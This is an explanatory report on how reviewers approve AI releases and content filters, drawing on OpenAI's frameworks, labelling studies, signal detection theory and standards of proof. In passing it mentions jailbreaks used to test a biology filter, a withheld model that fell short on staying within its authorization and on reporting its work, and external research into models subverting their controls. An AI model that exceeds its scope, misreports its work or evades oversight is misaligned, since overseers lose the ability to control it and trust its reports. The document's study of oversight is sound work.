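# Training and instructions for people who approve AI releases and content filters

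## Who reviews AI releases and content filters, and what they decide

Before a company releases an AI system to the public, someone decides whether the model, the trained program at the system's core, is safe enough. Companies also use content filters, which are automated classifiers that block or flag some of the messages users send and some of the answers the system gives. Someone has to decide whether each filter works well enough to depend on. A filter has to pass a test made of examples, so someone also has to read each example and decide whether it breaks the rules.

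A content reviewer judges single messages, images or answers against a rule. A release reviewer is the person or committee member who recommends or decides whether a model may be released. The job of approving the filter falls between these two roles and has no settled title. All three people need instructions, and a mistake in one person's instructions can carry over into the others' decisions.

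### Three decisions behind one release

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. The company treated it as highly capable in biology and chemistry, so it needed safeguards before release against people seeking help with biological weapons. OpenAI's system card for the release, a public account of the developer's tests and safeguards, includes examples of all three jobs.

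The content reviewers were biology experts who labelled a set of prompts and answers. The categories ranged from weapons work, through "dual use" help that could serve a vaccine laboratory or an attacker, to general scientific explanation. OpenAI deliberately made the set hard by including borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get round safeguards) that an earlier version of the filter had missed.

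OpenAI then used those labels to test the filter, which had two stages. A fast classifier picked out biology content, and a slower reasoning model decided whether that content belonged to a forbidden category. OpenAI set the first stage to catch at least 95% of biology content. On the experts' examples, the second stage caught 83.8% of what it should have caught (its recall), and 64.7% of what it flagged deserved flagging (its precision). OpenAI judged this good enough, accepting that the filter would sometimes block harmless uses in order to catch more dangerous ones. Others might worry that about one in six dangerous examples got past this stage, though the model's own training to refuse added further protection.

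The release decision came last. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, used a report on the safeguards as a whole to find that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. That finding included approval of the filter, so it relied in part on some biologists' decisions about individual prompts.

### How a labelling instruction reaches the release decision

The experts' labels were the standard for scoring the second stage of the filter, so the same filter would score differently against different labels.

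*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) includes one criterion under which content is unsafe only if it gives actionable detail about a harmful procedure, so merely asking for the procedure is allowed. Under another, explicit or dominant sensitive language is enough, even without practical guidance. Suppose a filter blocks 100 messages, of which 60 give instructions for a harmful procedure and 40 only ask for them. The filter's precision is 60% if the labelling instructions count only the first group as unsafe, and 100% if they count both. The person approving the filter would therefore judge it mediocre or perfect depending on the labelling instructions, and the release reviewer would adopt that judgement, perhaps without reading them.

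The layout of a labelling task can change the labels even when the definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues gave 917 people identical definitions of hate speech and offensive language and randomly assigned them to five layouts of the same task. People who answered both questions on one screen marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech, while those who went through all their tweets for hate speech first, and then again for offensive language, marked 33.5%. The researchers then trained a separate classifier on the labels from each layout. The classifiers differed only modestly on hate speech, with balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on hateful and other tweets) between 0.68 and 0.70 on a pooled test. But when the researchers measured how well each classifier ranked tweets, the layout used for the test labels made more difference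 than the layout used for the training labels. An approver sees only the test result, so the layout of the test-labelling task deserves at least as much care as that of the training task.

The wording of the question can matter much more than this. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, invented simple rules for four settings, including an office dress code and a policy for online comments. Some participants read the rule and answered whether an item broke it. Others never saw the rule and answered whether each of three features was present. The researchers counted any "yes" as a violation, because the rule forbade each feature. The factual questions produced more violations in every setting, although the two methods should logically agree. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and 15 to 20 points for school meals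 and pets. Filters trained on the factual labels then flagged too many items, by the standard of people who had read the rule. The average loss of accuracy was as large as the loss from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels.

These were crowdworkers applying invented rules, and experts on biological weapons may behave differently. But the result matters to anyone who approves a filter, because if the test labels come from the same factual questions as the training labels, the test will count the filter's excess accusations as correct. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest testing on labels from people who judged directly whether the rule was broken, in the setting where the filter will run.

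### Written and unwritten criteria

A written criterion is a condition that the instructions tell a reviewer to apply. An unwritten criterion is a consideration that affects the reviewer's decisions but isn't stated in the instructions. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same thing as "the implicit rules by which an annotator labels data".

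A group of 123 people rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. The instructions asked them to judge the chatbot's reply, but some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had behaved badly, even where the reply was harmless. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing outright, a point on which the instructions were unclear. A supervisor looking only at the labels could not tell these cases apart, because both were marked "unsafe" where the expert answer was "safe". The raters who judged the user had misunderstood the task and needed better training, while those who disliked evasive replies had found a gap in the policy that needed to be filled. Raters can also understand a clear rule but hold different values, and rewriting the rule won't change that.

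Release reviewers also have written criteria, but these are broad. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a system with "High" capability to have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm before the company deploys it. When the Safety Advisory Group approved the plan for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for life-sciences research, OpenAI reported the finding in nearly the same words. The decision depends on what "sufficiently" means, and unless a more detailed document defines it, committee members must rely on unwritten criteria.

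Public explanations of release decisions seldom include the threshold that was applied. A post on the forum LessWrong, *chatgpt agent evals and safeguards*, complained that outsiders could not tell which test results would have worried OpenAI. When the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on how it reported its work to users. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also quoted Jain on the trade-off between keeping a model in scope and keeping it from giving up too easily. These remarks identify the considerations but leave open how many lapses of scope OpenAI would have tolerated, or how much persistence would have justified a lapse.

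Nobody can debate, teach or test a rule that exists only in reviewers' habits, even if the rule is a good one. The reviewers who disliked evasive replies had a point, for example, and a company might well decide to adopt their view.

### Instructions, training, incentives and authority

At least four things influence a reviewer's decision, so when a reviewer decides badly, the instructions are often the wrong thing to fix.

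Instructions state what a reviewer should look for and what to do on finding it. Training teaches the reviewer to apply them, usually through practice on cases whose answers are already settled. In the experiment by Kern and colleagues, the definitions that participants could reopen at any time were instructions, and the tutorial of example tweets before the task was a rudimentary form of training.

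Incentives are what a reviewer gains or loses by deciding one way or the other. For a content reviewer, they can be as small as saving a few clicks. Kern and colleagues cite survey research in which respondents gave false answers to shorten a questionnaire, and they suspect that tired participants labelled their second batch of tweets less carefully. For a release reviewer, the incentives are commercial. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on the allegation. If it were true, better wording in the release criteria would do little to change that culture.

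Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's management makes the final decision, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Management can therefore reject an adviser's recommendation, however well trained the adviser is. Outside bodies can also have authority over releases. In June 2026, the US government was to approve access to a preview of GPT-5.6 one customer at a time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

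### Sensitivity and decision threshold

If the instructions are at fault, two different things could be wrong with the decisions they produce. Psychologists separate them with signal detection theory, which they developed in the 1940s and 1950s for problems such as reading radar screens. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) applies the theory to people who label online posts. As a reviewer reads a post, evidence of a violation builds up. If the evidence passes a certain level, the reviewer reports a violation, and otherwise lets the post through.

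That level, the decision threshold, is how much evidence of a problem a reviewer needs before flagging or refusing. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer tells bad cases from good ones, whatever the threshold. Flagging a bad case is a hit, and flagging a good case is a false alarm.

The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). In the simplest version of the theory, the evidence from good cases follows a bell curve with its centre at 0, the evidence from bad cases follows a bell curve of the same width with its centre further up the scale, and d′ is the distance between the centres in standard deviations. It follows from the two rates:

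d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

Two hypothetical reviewers, Anna and Ben, both have d′ = 2. Anna flags a case once the evidence passes 1, halfway between the curves, while Ben waits until it passes 1.5. Each reviews 1,000 messages, 100 of them bad.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
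| Decision threshold | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Hit rate | 84% | 69% |
| False-alarm rate | 16% | 7% |
| Bad messages caught, of 100 | 84 | 69 |
| Good messages flagged, of 900 | 143 | 60 |
| Correct decisions overall | 84% | 91% |

Anna and Ben are equally good at telling good messages from bad. Ben looks better only because most of the messages are harmless. If half of them were bad, Anna would still be right 84% of the time and Ben would drop to 81%. *Ask More, Hear Less* (2026) notes more generally that two systems with the same sensitivity can have very different hit rates if one is more conservative.

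Suppose a manager rewrites Ben's instructions and his hit rate rises from 69% to 84%. Whether he has improved depends on his false alarm rate. If it has risen from 7% to 16%, he now performs like Anna, with a different threshold but the same sensitivity (d′) of 2. If it is still 7%, his d′ has risen to about 2.5 and he has become better at the job. Instructions can change the threshold, the sensitivity or both. When the threshold is in the wrong place, reviewers need a plain statement of which error is worse and how much evidence is enough. Reviewers with low sensitivity need sharper definitions, practice on worked cases or better information about the case. Telling them to "be more careful" will mostly just move the threshold.

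It is often hard to predict whether a change will affect sensitivity or the threshold. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which deals with AI systems that accept or reject another system's recommendations, suggests that a long display of reasoning might do either. It might make errors harder to spot, which would lower sensitivity, or make reviewers more suspicious of both sound and faulty work, which would move the threshold. Balagopalan and colleagues found more violations under factual questions, which looks like a threshold effect. They suggest that people who judge a rule may give more weight to the harm of a false accusation and so let close calls pass, but they did not test this interpretation.

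The published figures for a filter often don't settle the matter either. ChatGPT agent's second-stage filter had a recall of 83.8%, almost exactly Anna's hit rate, but its false-alarm rate can't be calculated from recall and precision without knowing what share of the test examples were bad. If half were bad, the filter wrongly flagged about 46% of the good ones; if a fifth were, about 11%. Those rates would mean very different filter quality, so an approver should ask for the missing number.

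The theory needs cases with settled right answers, so it is hard to apply where experts disagree about the rule itself. *Fairness On The Ground* also warns that the theory gives the wrong threshold when the evidence falls into three clusters instead of two.

The larger limit is that only one of the three jobs is easy to measure this way. Experimenters have randomly assigned content reviewers to different instructions and counted what changed. The same experiments show how labels alter a filter and its test scores, but nobody seems to have run one on the people who read those scores and approve the filter. For release reviewers, the evidence is mostly company documents, press reports and accounts of what went wrong. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers often don't spell out how they combine separate risks into one verdict,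 and that outsiders know far less about decisions to use a model inside the company than about public releases. Secrecy explains part of the gap in evidence, and the small number of release decisions explains some of the rest. A volunteer can label 50 tweets in one sitting, while a release committee sees only a handful of models in a year. When the committee refuses a model, nobody finds out whether the refusal was correct.

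## What current rules ask of people who approve AI releases

OpenAI publishes the procedure that its release reviewers follow, mostly in two documents. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to the most severe risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. When OpenAI (2026) published the second document, it wrote that the first "remains the foundation" of its approach, and the first still sets out who decides what.

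### From test results to a decision

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that the Preparedness Framework covers. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance. A model that reaches it may be dangerously capable in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which might mean laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts.

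There are two capability thresholds. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a model with Critical capability brings a meaningful risk of a new kind. For a High model, staff also write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways in which the harm could come about, match each one to a safeguard, present evidence on how well the safeguards work, and estimate the risk that remains. They should also point out any notable limitations in this information. (OpenAI notes that its pair of reports parallels the ones in Anthropic's policy.)

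The Safety Advisory Group reads both reports. It can recommend release if it is confident that the safeguards are good enough, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a more limited release. Its recommendation then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or someone they designate.

| Who | Role in the decision | Limits on that role |
|---|---|---|
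| Staff | Test the model and write the two reports | The framework names no team and no required qualifications |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges the risk and makes a recommendation | Can't block a release |
| Chief executive or delegate | Accepts the remaining risk and decides | The board can reverse the decision |
| Board's Safety and Security Committee | Can review decisions and demand reports | No rule makes a release wait for its approval |

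The chief executive has a great deal of control over the advisers. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them, and picks the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Leadership can also make decisions without the group's participation, and OpenAI specifies that the group has no power to "filibuster".

A member who thinks a launch is unsafe can say so, and OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning. But that member's seat depends on the people whose launch they opposed, so objecting several times in a year would take courage. The main protection is the board, which can overrule the chief executive but may have to notice the problem first. Ordinary employees can also request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive material, and report suspected violations of the framework.

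OpenAI designed this procedure mainly for public releases but has since added decisions earlier in a model's life. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's development and use into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group "may" take part in these reviews, which leaves it unclear who has the authority to hold a model back when the group isn't involved.

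OpenAI also wants reviewers to have better documents at these earlier points. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that the company should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star", so for now its reviewers will read something less rigorous.

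### What "sufficiently minimize" leaves to judgement

The standard for a High model is still worded as "sufficiently minimize". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* puts it more plainly as "safe enough to deploy", but that wording is no more exact.

For each safeguard, OpenAI has staff choose a way to measure how well it works and an "efficacy threshold" for it to meet. The requirement that the first stage of ChatGPT agent's filter catch at least 95% of biology content looks like such a threshold. But the company sets these figures separately for each deployment and gives no rule for combining them. If one safeguard narrowly misses its threshold and another easily exceeds its own, the reviewers have to decide whether the safeguards together are sufficient.

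Other parts of the standard are just as open to interpretation. One way to show that the safeguards are adequate is to show that monitoring will stop malicious users before they cause "an unacceptable scale of harm" and within "an acceptable time frame". The reviewer has to decide how much harm is unacceptable and what time frame is acceptable.

Deciding whether a model has High capability is also difficult. In biology and chemistry, the test is whether the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create a known threat. Two reviewers can read this test correctly and still disagree about the same result. Suppose novices complete three of the ten steps in a harmless stand-in task with 2021 tools, and five with the model. One reviewer might call the assistance meaningful because the novices got much further. Another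 might say the model hasn't enabled anyone to create anything, because nobody finished.

The Frontier Governance Framework gives examples for each level of capability, but some are hard to tell apart. At the lowest tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, a model "troubleshoots common failure modes without prompting" and gives step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. At the next tier, it gives accurate and detailed information that "enables accurate and successful troubleshooting". The lower tier seems intended for models that give minor help to experts, and the higher tier for models that give serious help to novices. A reviewer who looked only at the examples could easily put the same transcript in either tier.

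The two documents also define severe harm differently. The Preparedness Framework defines it as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Frontier Governance Framework includes among its risks a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. A release that might contribute to an attack killing 200 people therefore meets only the second definition. It's unclear how much this changes in practice, because the test for biological and chemical capability is almost word for word the same in both documents. A reviewer could easily apply that test as before without asking whether the lower figure for deaths should make it stricter.

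When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges safeguards, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. If a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. One reasonable argument for this policy is that withholding a capability prevents little harm if attackers can get it elsewhere. But the policy also means that reviewers must assess a competitor's safeguards from public evidence, and that they could approve a release they would have refused a few months earlier.

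The rules can conflict when reviewers are unsure. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. In signal detection terms, it set a low decision threshold for declaring a model dangerous. But the Safety Advisory Group is also supposed to make any further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". A reviewer who wants another month of testing has to weigh that instruction against the need to be confident, and OpenAI doesn't say which should take priority.

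The 2025 rule for Critical models required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had no such model at the time and expected to update the framework before it did. In August 2026 the company was preparing a new version and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, linked the rewrite to a model called Astra, which was getting close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra had met that threshold. OpenAI seems to have been working out the Critical standard at about the time its reviewers first needed one.

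The Frontier Governance Framework requires OpenAI to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might stop holding. This should help with the vagueness. A reviewer might write, for example, that a filter is good enough as long as only verified laboratories can use the model. If the company later opens the model to everyone, it can easily tell which approval to revisit. Writing down the justification also brings out assumptions that reviewers might otherwise never mention, although outsiders benefit only if OpenAI publishes it in enough detail.

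### What outside assessors can examine

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI decides whether to involve outside experts. The company will arrange independent tests of a model if it decides that a release warrants them and if good testers are available, and the Safety Advisory Group "may" ask for an independent opinion on the evidence. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how outside teams tested GPT-5, using their own methods to assess particular capabilities, such as working autonomously for long periods or deceiving the people overseeing the model. Their task did not include reviewing the company's decision about the model.

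In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations whose staff would work with its internal systems. ITPro reported that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has one of the larger roles. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team wants to know whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. It asks whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened while OpenAI staff were using the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

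METR, which measures what AI systems can do autonomously, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also reached a preliminary agreement on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but they hadn't settled its scope when OpenAI announced the agreements.

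Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers will help monitor and debug training runs, mostly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi wrote that this looked a lot like contract work.

Transluce's work comes closest to examining how release decisions are made. Its first assessment, lasting six weeks, will examine the quality and coverage of the tests that OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment after training. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to carry out a second assessment, of about eight weeks, in early 2027. Transluce would then receive information on how test results inform decisions to release a model. This second assessment is the only part of the programme that would look at how release reviewers use their evidence.

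Apollo may see relevant code, training data, records of some training processes and intermediate versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold anything simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can talk to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, and must send any follow-up about confidential information through OpenAI.

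Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi also quotes an unusual rule that Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently.

If an engineer mentions that a manager dismissed a failed test, but Apollo finds no record of this and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo must leave the claim out of its report. Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers would have to guess what was left out. Transluce can't share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

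OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods. Conflicts of interest are a practical concern in such a small field. thezvi cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined.

### The dispute over narrow access

Critics mainly complain that OpenAI promised more than this. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them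 could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that talking to staff is how outsiders find out what they have failed to ask about.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar objections. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. Altman had already made the promise in public, so Balesni asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" OpenAI had reportedly dismissed the three over how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration. They have a grievance, but they also have direct experience of how the company handles such collaborations.

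OpenAI replied that it was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. It told NPR that embedded evaluations currently have no standards and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and the attestation process lets them use what they learn informally.

Some of this is persuasive. A team of six can't read everything in four months, and an assessor studying one training run has no obvious need for the whole company's messages. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, thought the METR agreement was extremely narrow but the collaborations were a reasonable first step. The point about missing standards is weaker, because Altman himself had already chosen a rough standard, "employee level".

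The larger problem for anyone interested in release decisions is the scope of the assessments. As thezvi points out, none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo might find that a model subverts its controls but never learn what the Safety Advisory Group was told about it, or how the group weighed it against a launch date. Such evidence is more likely to turn up in messages and interviews, which OpenAI has restricted access to, than in training data.

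The argument continued after the work was announced. In December 2026, the Arabic-language news site Elbadil reported that Apollo's Alex Meinke had complained that OpenAI limited the assessment to one part of a single model's training. An OpenAI employee replied that this part was the model's full training trajectory. The report is uncorroborated, but if it's accurate, the two sides disagreed about what their agreed scope covered, which is a good reason to define such terms precisely before an assessment starts.

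### Competence and training

Current law sets few requirements for the people who approve AI releases. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. The Act doesn't require the reviewers to have any qualifications or training.

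Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, Article 26 will require organisations that use such systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 will require developers to design the systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, resist relying on them too much, and override them. These duties would cover a recruiter who uses software to screen job applications, but not a committee deciding whether to release the general-purpose model on which the software runs, although a mistake by the committee could affect far more people.

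OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework makes the company's Irish subsidiary responsible for complying with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and gives that subsidiary's board oversight of the risks for EU purposes. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a deployment.

Neither framework requires training for members of the Safety Advisory Group. The Preparedness Framework calls for "a diversity of perspectives" on the evidence. Rotating the membership should bring in fresh views, and reappointments should preserve some experience. But new members don't have to study past decisions, practise on old cases or show that they can spot a weak Safeguards Report. The Frontier Governance Framework mentions regular training for personnel, but to protect against insider threats.

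OpenAI expects more of some other reviewers. If its safety argument depends on a person stepping in when a monitor flags an AI agent's action, the suggested evidence includes a study showing that people with the relevant expertise reliably understand such flags and act on them before significant harm occurs. For the human teams that monitor misuse, the company suggests examining their past performance and testing how accurately each review mechanism detects violations. It sets no comparable expectations for the committee that reads the results.

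The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework may prepare approvers slightly less well than the earlier version did. In its list of changes, OpenAI wrote that it was giving "safety drills" a lower priority, in favour of continuous attacks on its models and tests of its safeguards. Attacking a model is a good way to find weaknesses in its safeguards, but it gives the Safety Advisory Group no practice in deciding what to do about them.

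## Setting the criteria and the standard of proof for an approval

A committee that has to decide whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk needs more detailed instructions than that. They should specify what evidence counts, what to do if some of it is missing, who has the burden of proof, how strong the proof must be, and what happens if one member isn't convinced. Any of these choices can change the verdict on the same model. A company can make nearly all of them before anyone runs a test, and established risk management standards recommend doing so. According to Ziosi and colleagues, organisations usually set their criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before they identify and measure particular risks.

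### The question and the evidence

The question that a committee answers should name the version of the model, the users, the safeguards and the limit on risk. "Is this model safe?" is a poor question because the answer depends on who can use the model and with what safeguards. The question should also be about an outcome. "Has the team completed the required tests?" is easier to answer, but a team can complete every test and still have a dangerous model. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, similarly argue that a safety case has to be about an outcome, such as the system being safe enough, and that following a good process doesn't establish this.

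As an example of such a limit, Buhl and colleagues suggest a chance of less than one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. No committee could check this directly, because demonstrating it from experience alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 30 million years of use without such an event. Their sketch instead divides the question into smaller ones that tests can answer, about whether the model has particular dangerous capabilities. The committee should then ask why a model without those capabilities would stay under the limit, since the tests don't show that.

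Approvals should also have an end date. The sketch allows for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and tools, and calls for a new safety case once the model improves by more than that.

Rules about evidence matter most when the results are mixed. Suppose a model fails a test four times, with slightly different settings each time, and passes the fifth time. An approver who sees only the last result will think better of the model than one who sees all five, and after enough attempts even a bad model may pass by luck. The instructions should therefore admit every run as evidence, require the team to explain how it produced each result, and treat results from earlier versions as background. They should also exclude facts that have no bearing on safety, such as the launch date.

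### Missing evidence and the burden of proof

Suppose a study of whether novices could misuse the model is running two weeks late. One committee might approve the release because nobody has found a danger, while another might refuse because nobody has shown the model to be safe. There is no evidence for either committee to misread, so they disagree because they have different defaults.

Buhl and colleagues write that the reader of a safety case assumes the system is unsafe unless the developer makes a convincing argument to the contrary. The burden of proof is therefore on the developer. Without this rule, a reviewer who feels uneasy about a model may think she has to prove the danger herself, using only the documents that the release team chose to give her.

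Under a strict default, a reviewer who wants to refuse can always find another gap, because nobody can test everything. The instructions can limit this by setting a separate default for each piece of evidence that might be missing. For example, if the filter has no test result, the company doesn't release the model. If nobody has tested the filter in Portuguese, the company releases the model without support for Portuguese. The release team then knows which gaps would block the release while it still has time to fill them.

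### How strong the proof must be

Courts have worked for centuries on how to set a standard of proof. American law has three main standards. A "preponderance of the evidence" means a claim is more likely true than not. "Clear and convincing evidence" is stricter, and "beyond a reasonable doubt" is stricter still. If jurors understand these phrases, they should find for the plaintiff less often as the standard rises.

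In *Legal vs. Quantified Definitions of Standards of Proof* (1985), Kagehiro and Stanton found that mock jurors decided for the plaintiff less often under stricter standards when the standards were expressed as probabilities, but not when they were given as legal definitions. Kagehiro reviewed this research in *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions* (1990) and suggested that a number is clearer because people know where it sits between 0 and 100%. The 1990 review reports that combining a number with the legal wording also worked, although the 1985 experiments had found that it didn't.

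In a later experiment, *Determinations of mental retardation*, 139 undergraduates read a transcript and decided whether a defendant had an intellectual disability. Here too, including a numerical definition affected their decisions, as did the standard of proof.

Stating the standard of proof as a number doesn't guarantee correct verdicts. In *Mock jurors made mistakes assigning liability*, Lariviere (2015) found errors even when both the standard and the evidence were clear and precise. In *Adding a numerical description to civil standard of proof jury instructions*, McKinlay (2017) gave 67 law students a mock civil trial in which the evidence put the probability of liability at 70%, 51% or 50.01%. Telling them that "more probable than not" meant 51% did not solve the problem of incorrect verdicts.

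These findings are compatible because Kagehiro looked at whether verdicts moved in the right direction as the standard changed, while Lariviere and McKinlay looked at whether individual verdicts were right. In signal detection terms, giving people a number seems to move their decision threshold without necessarily raising their sensitivity.

Experienced professionals also disagree about what the phrases mean. *Legal Standards by the Numbers* reports a survey that asked judges to express several legal standards as percentages. Their figures for "probable cause" varied widely and were, on the whole, nearly identical to their figures for a preponderance of the evidence, though the law defines the two differently. Length of tenure made no significant difference. A release committee that meets a few times a year is therefore unlikely to develop a shared understanding of such phrases through experience.

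Jurors may also adjust the standard of proof depending on the defendant. Conklin, in *Reasonable Doubt Ratcheting*, found that they demanded more proof to convict a sympathetic defendant and less to convict an unsympathetic one. Release reviewers often judge the work of colleagues they like, so sympathy would tend to lower the proof they require for approval.

A company that wants to use a number still has to choose one. A simple way is to compare the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be a reviewer's confidence that a release is safe, *L* the loss from approving an unsafe release, and *D* the loss from refusing a safe one. Approval has the lower expected loss when

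(1 − *p*) × *L* < *p* × *D*, or equivalently *p* > *L* / (*L* + *D*).

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that makes a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a juror should convict only when at least 10/11 (about 91%) sure of guilt. By the same reasoning, if a company thinks a wrongful approval is 99 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, its reviewers should approve only when at least 99% sure that approval is right.

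For a model that might help someone kill thousands of people, the ratio could be so large that no honest reviewer would be sure enough to approve it. It would then be better for the company to reduce the possible loss, perhaps by offering the model only to verified laboratories, than to argue over tiny differences in how sure the reviewer is. Choosing the ratio is a value judgement, and management should make it openly because otherwise each reviewer will privately make a different one.

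The jury research applies only partly to AI approvals. Mock jurors are usually laypeople deciding a single invented case, while release reviewers have expertise and may see the same kind of evidence many times. People in both settings probably interpret words such as "sufficiently" differently, but the effects may not be the same size. Statisticians can calculate their confidence that a filter catches 90% of violations, whereas "95% sure that this model is safe" is always someone's opinion. Writing that number down is still useful, because a committee can ask its members for their figures before the meeting and find out whether they have been applying the same standard.

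### What one objection can do

Suppose each of a committee's five members independently has a 60% chance of objecting to an unsafe model and a 10% chance of objecting to a safe one. The number of objections needed to stop a release then greatly affects how often the committee stops unsafe models and how often it stops safe ones.

| Objections needed to stop a release | Unsafe models stopped | Safe models stopped |
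|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 41% |
| Two | 91% | 8% |
| Three, a majority | 68% | 1% |

The invented figures make committees look more effective than they would be, because members who read the same report tend to miss the same problems. If all five always agreed, every voting rule would stop 60% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. Members might also object less often if they knew that a single objection would cancel a launch. Still, a majority vote is a strange choice for a company that thinks wrongly approving a model is far worse than wrongly refusing one.

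A compromise is to let a single objection pause a release without cancelling it. The objector has to name the criterion the model fails and say what evidence would settle the matter, and the release team has to answer in writing. A mistaken objection therefore does little harm. The company can reserve an outright veto for a few problems it lists in advance, such as the team having tested a different version of the model from the one it plans to release.

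### Fixing the criteria before the results arrive

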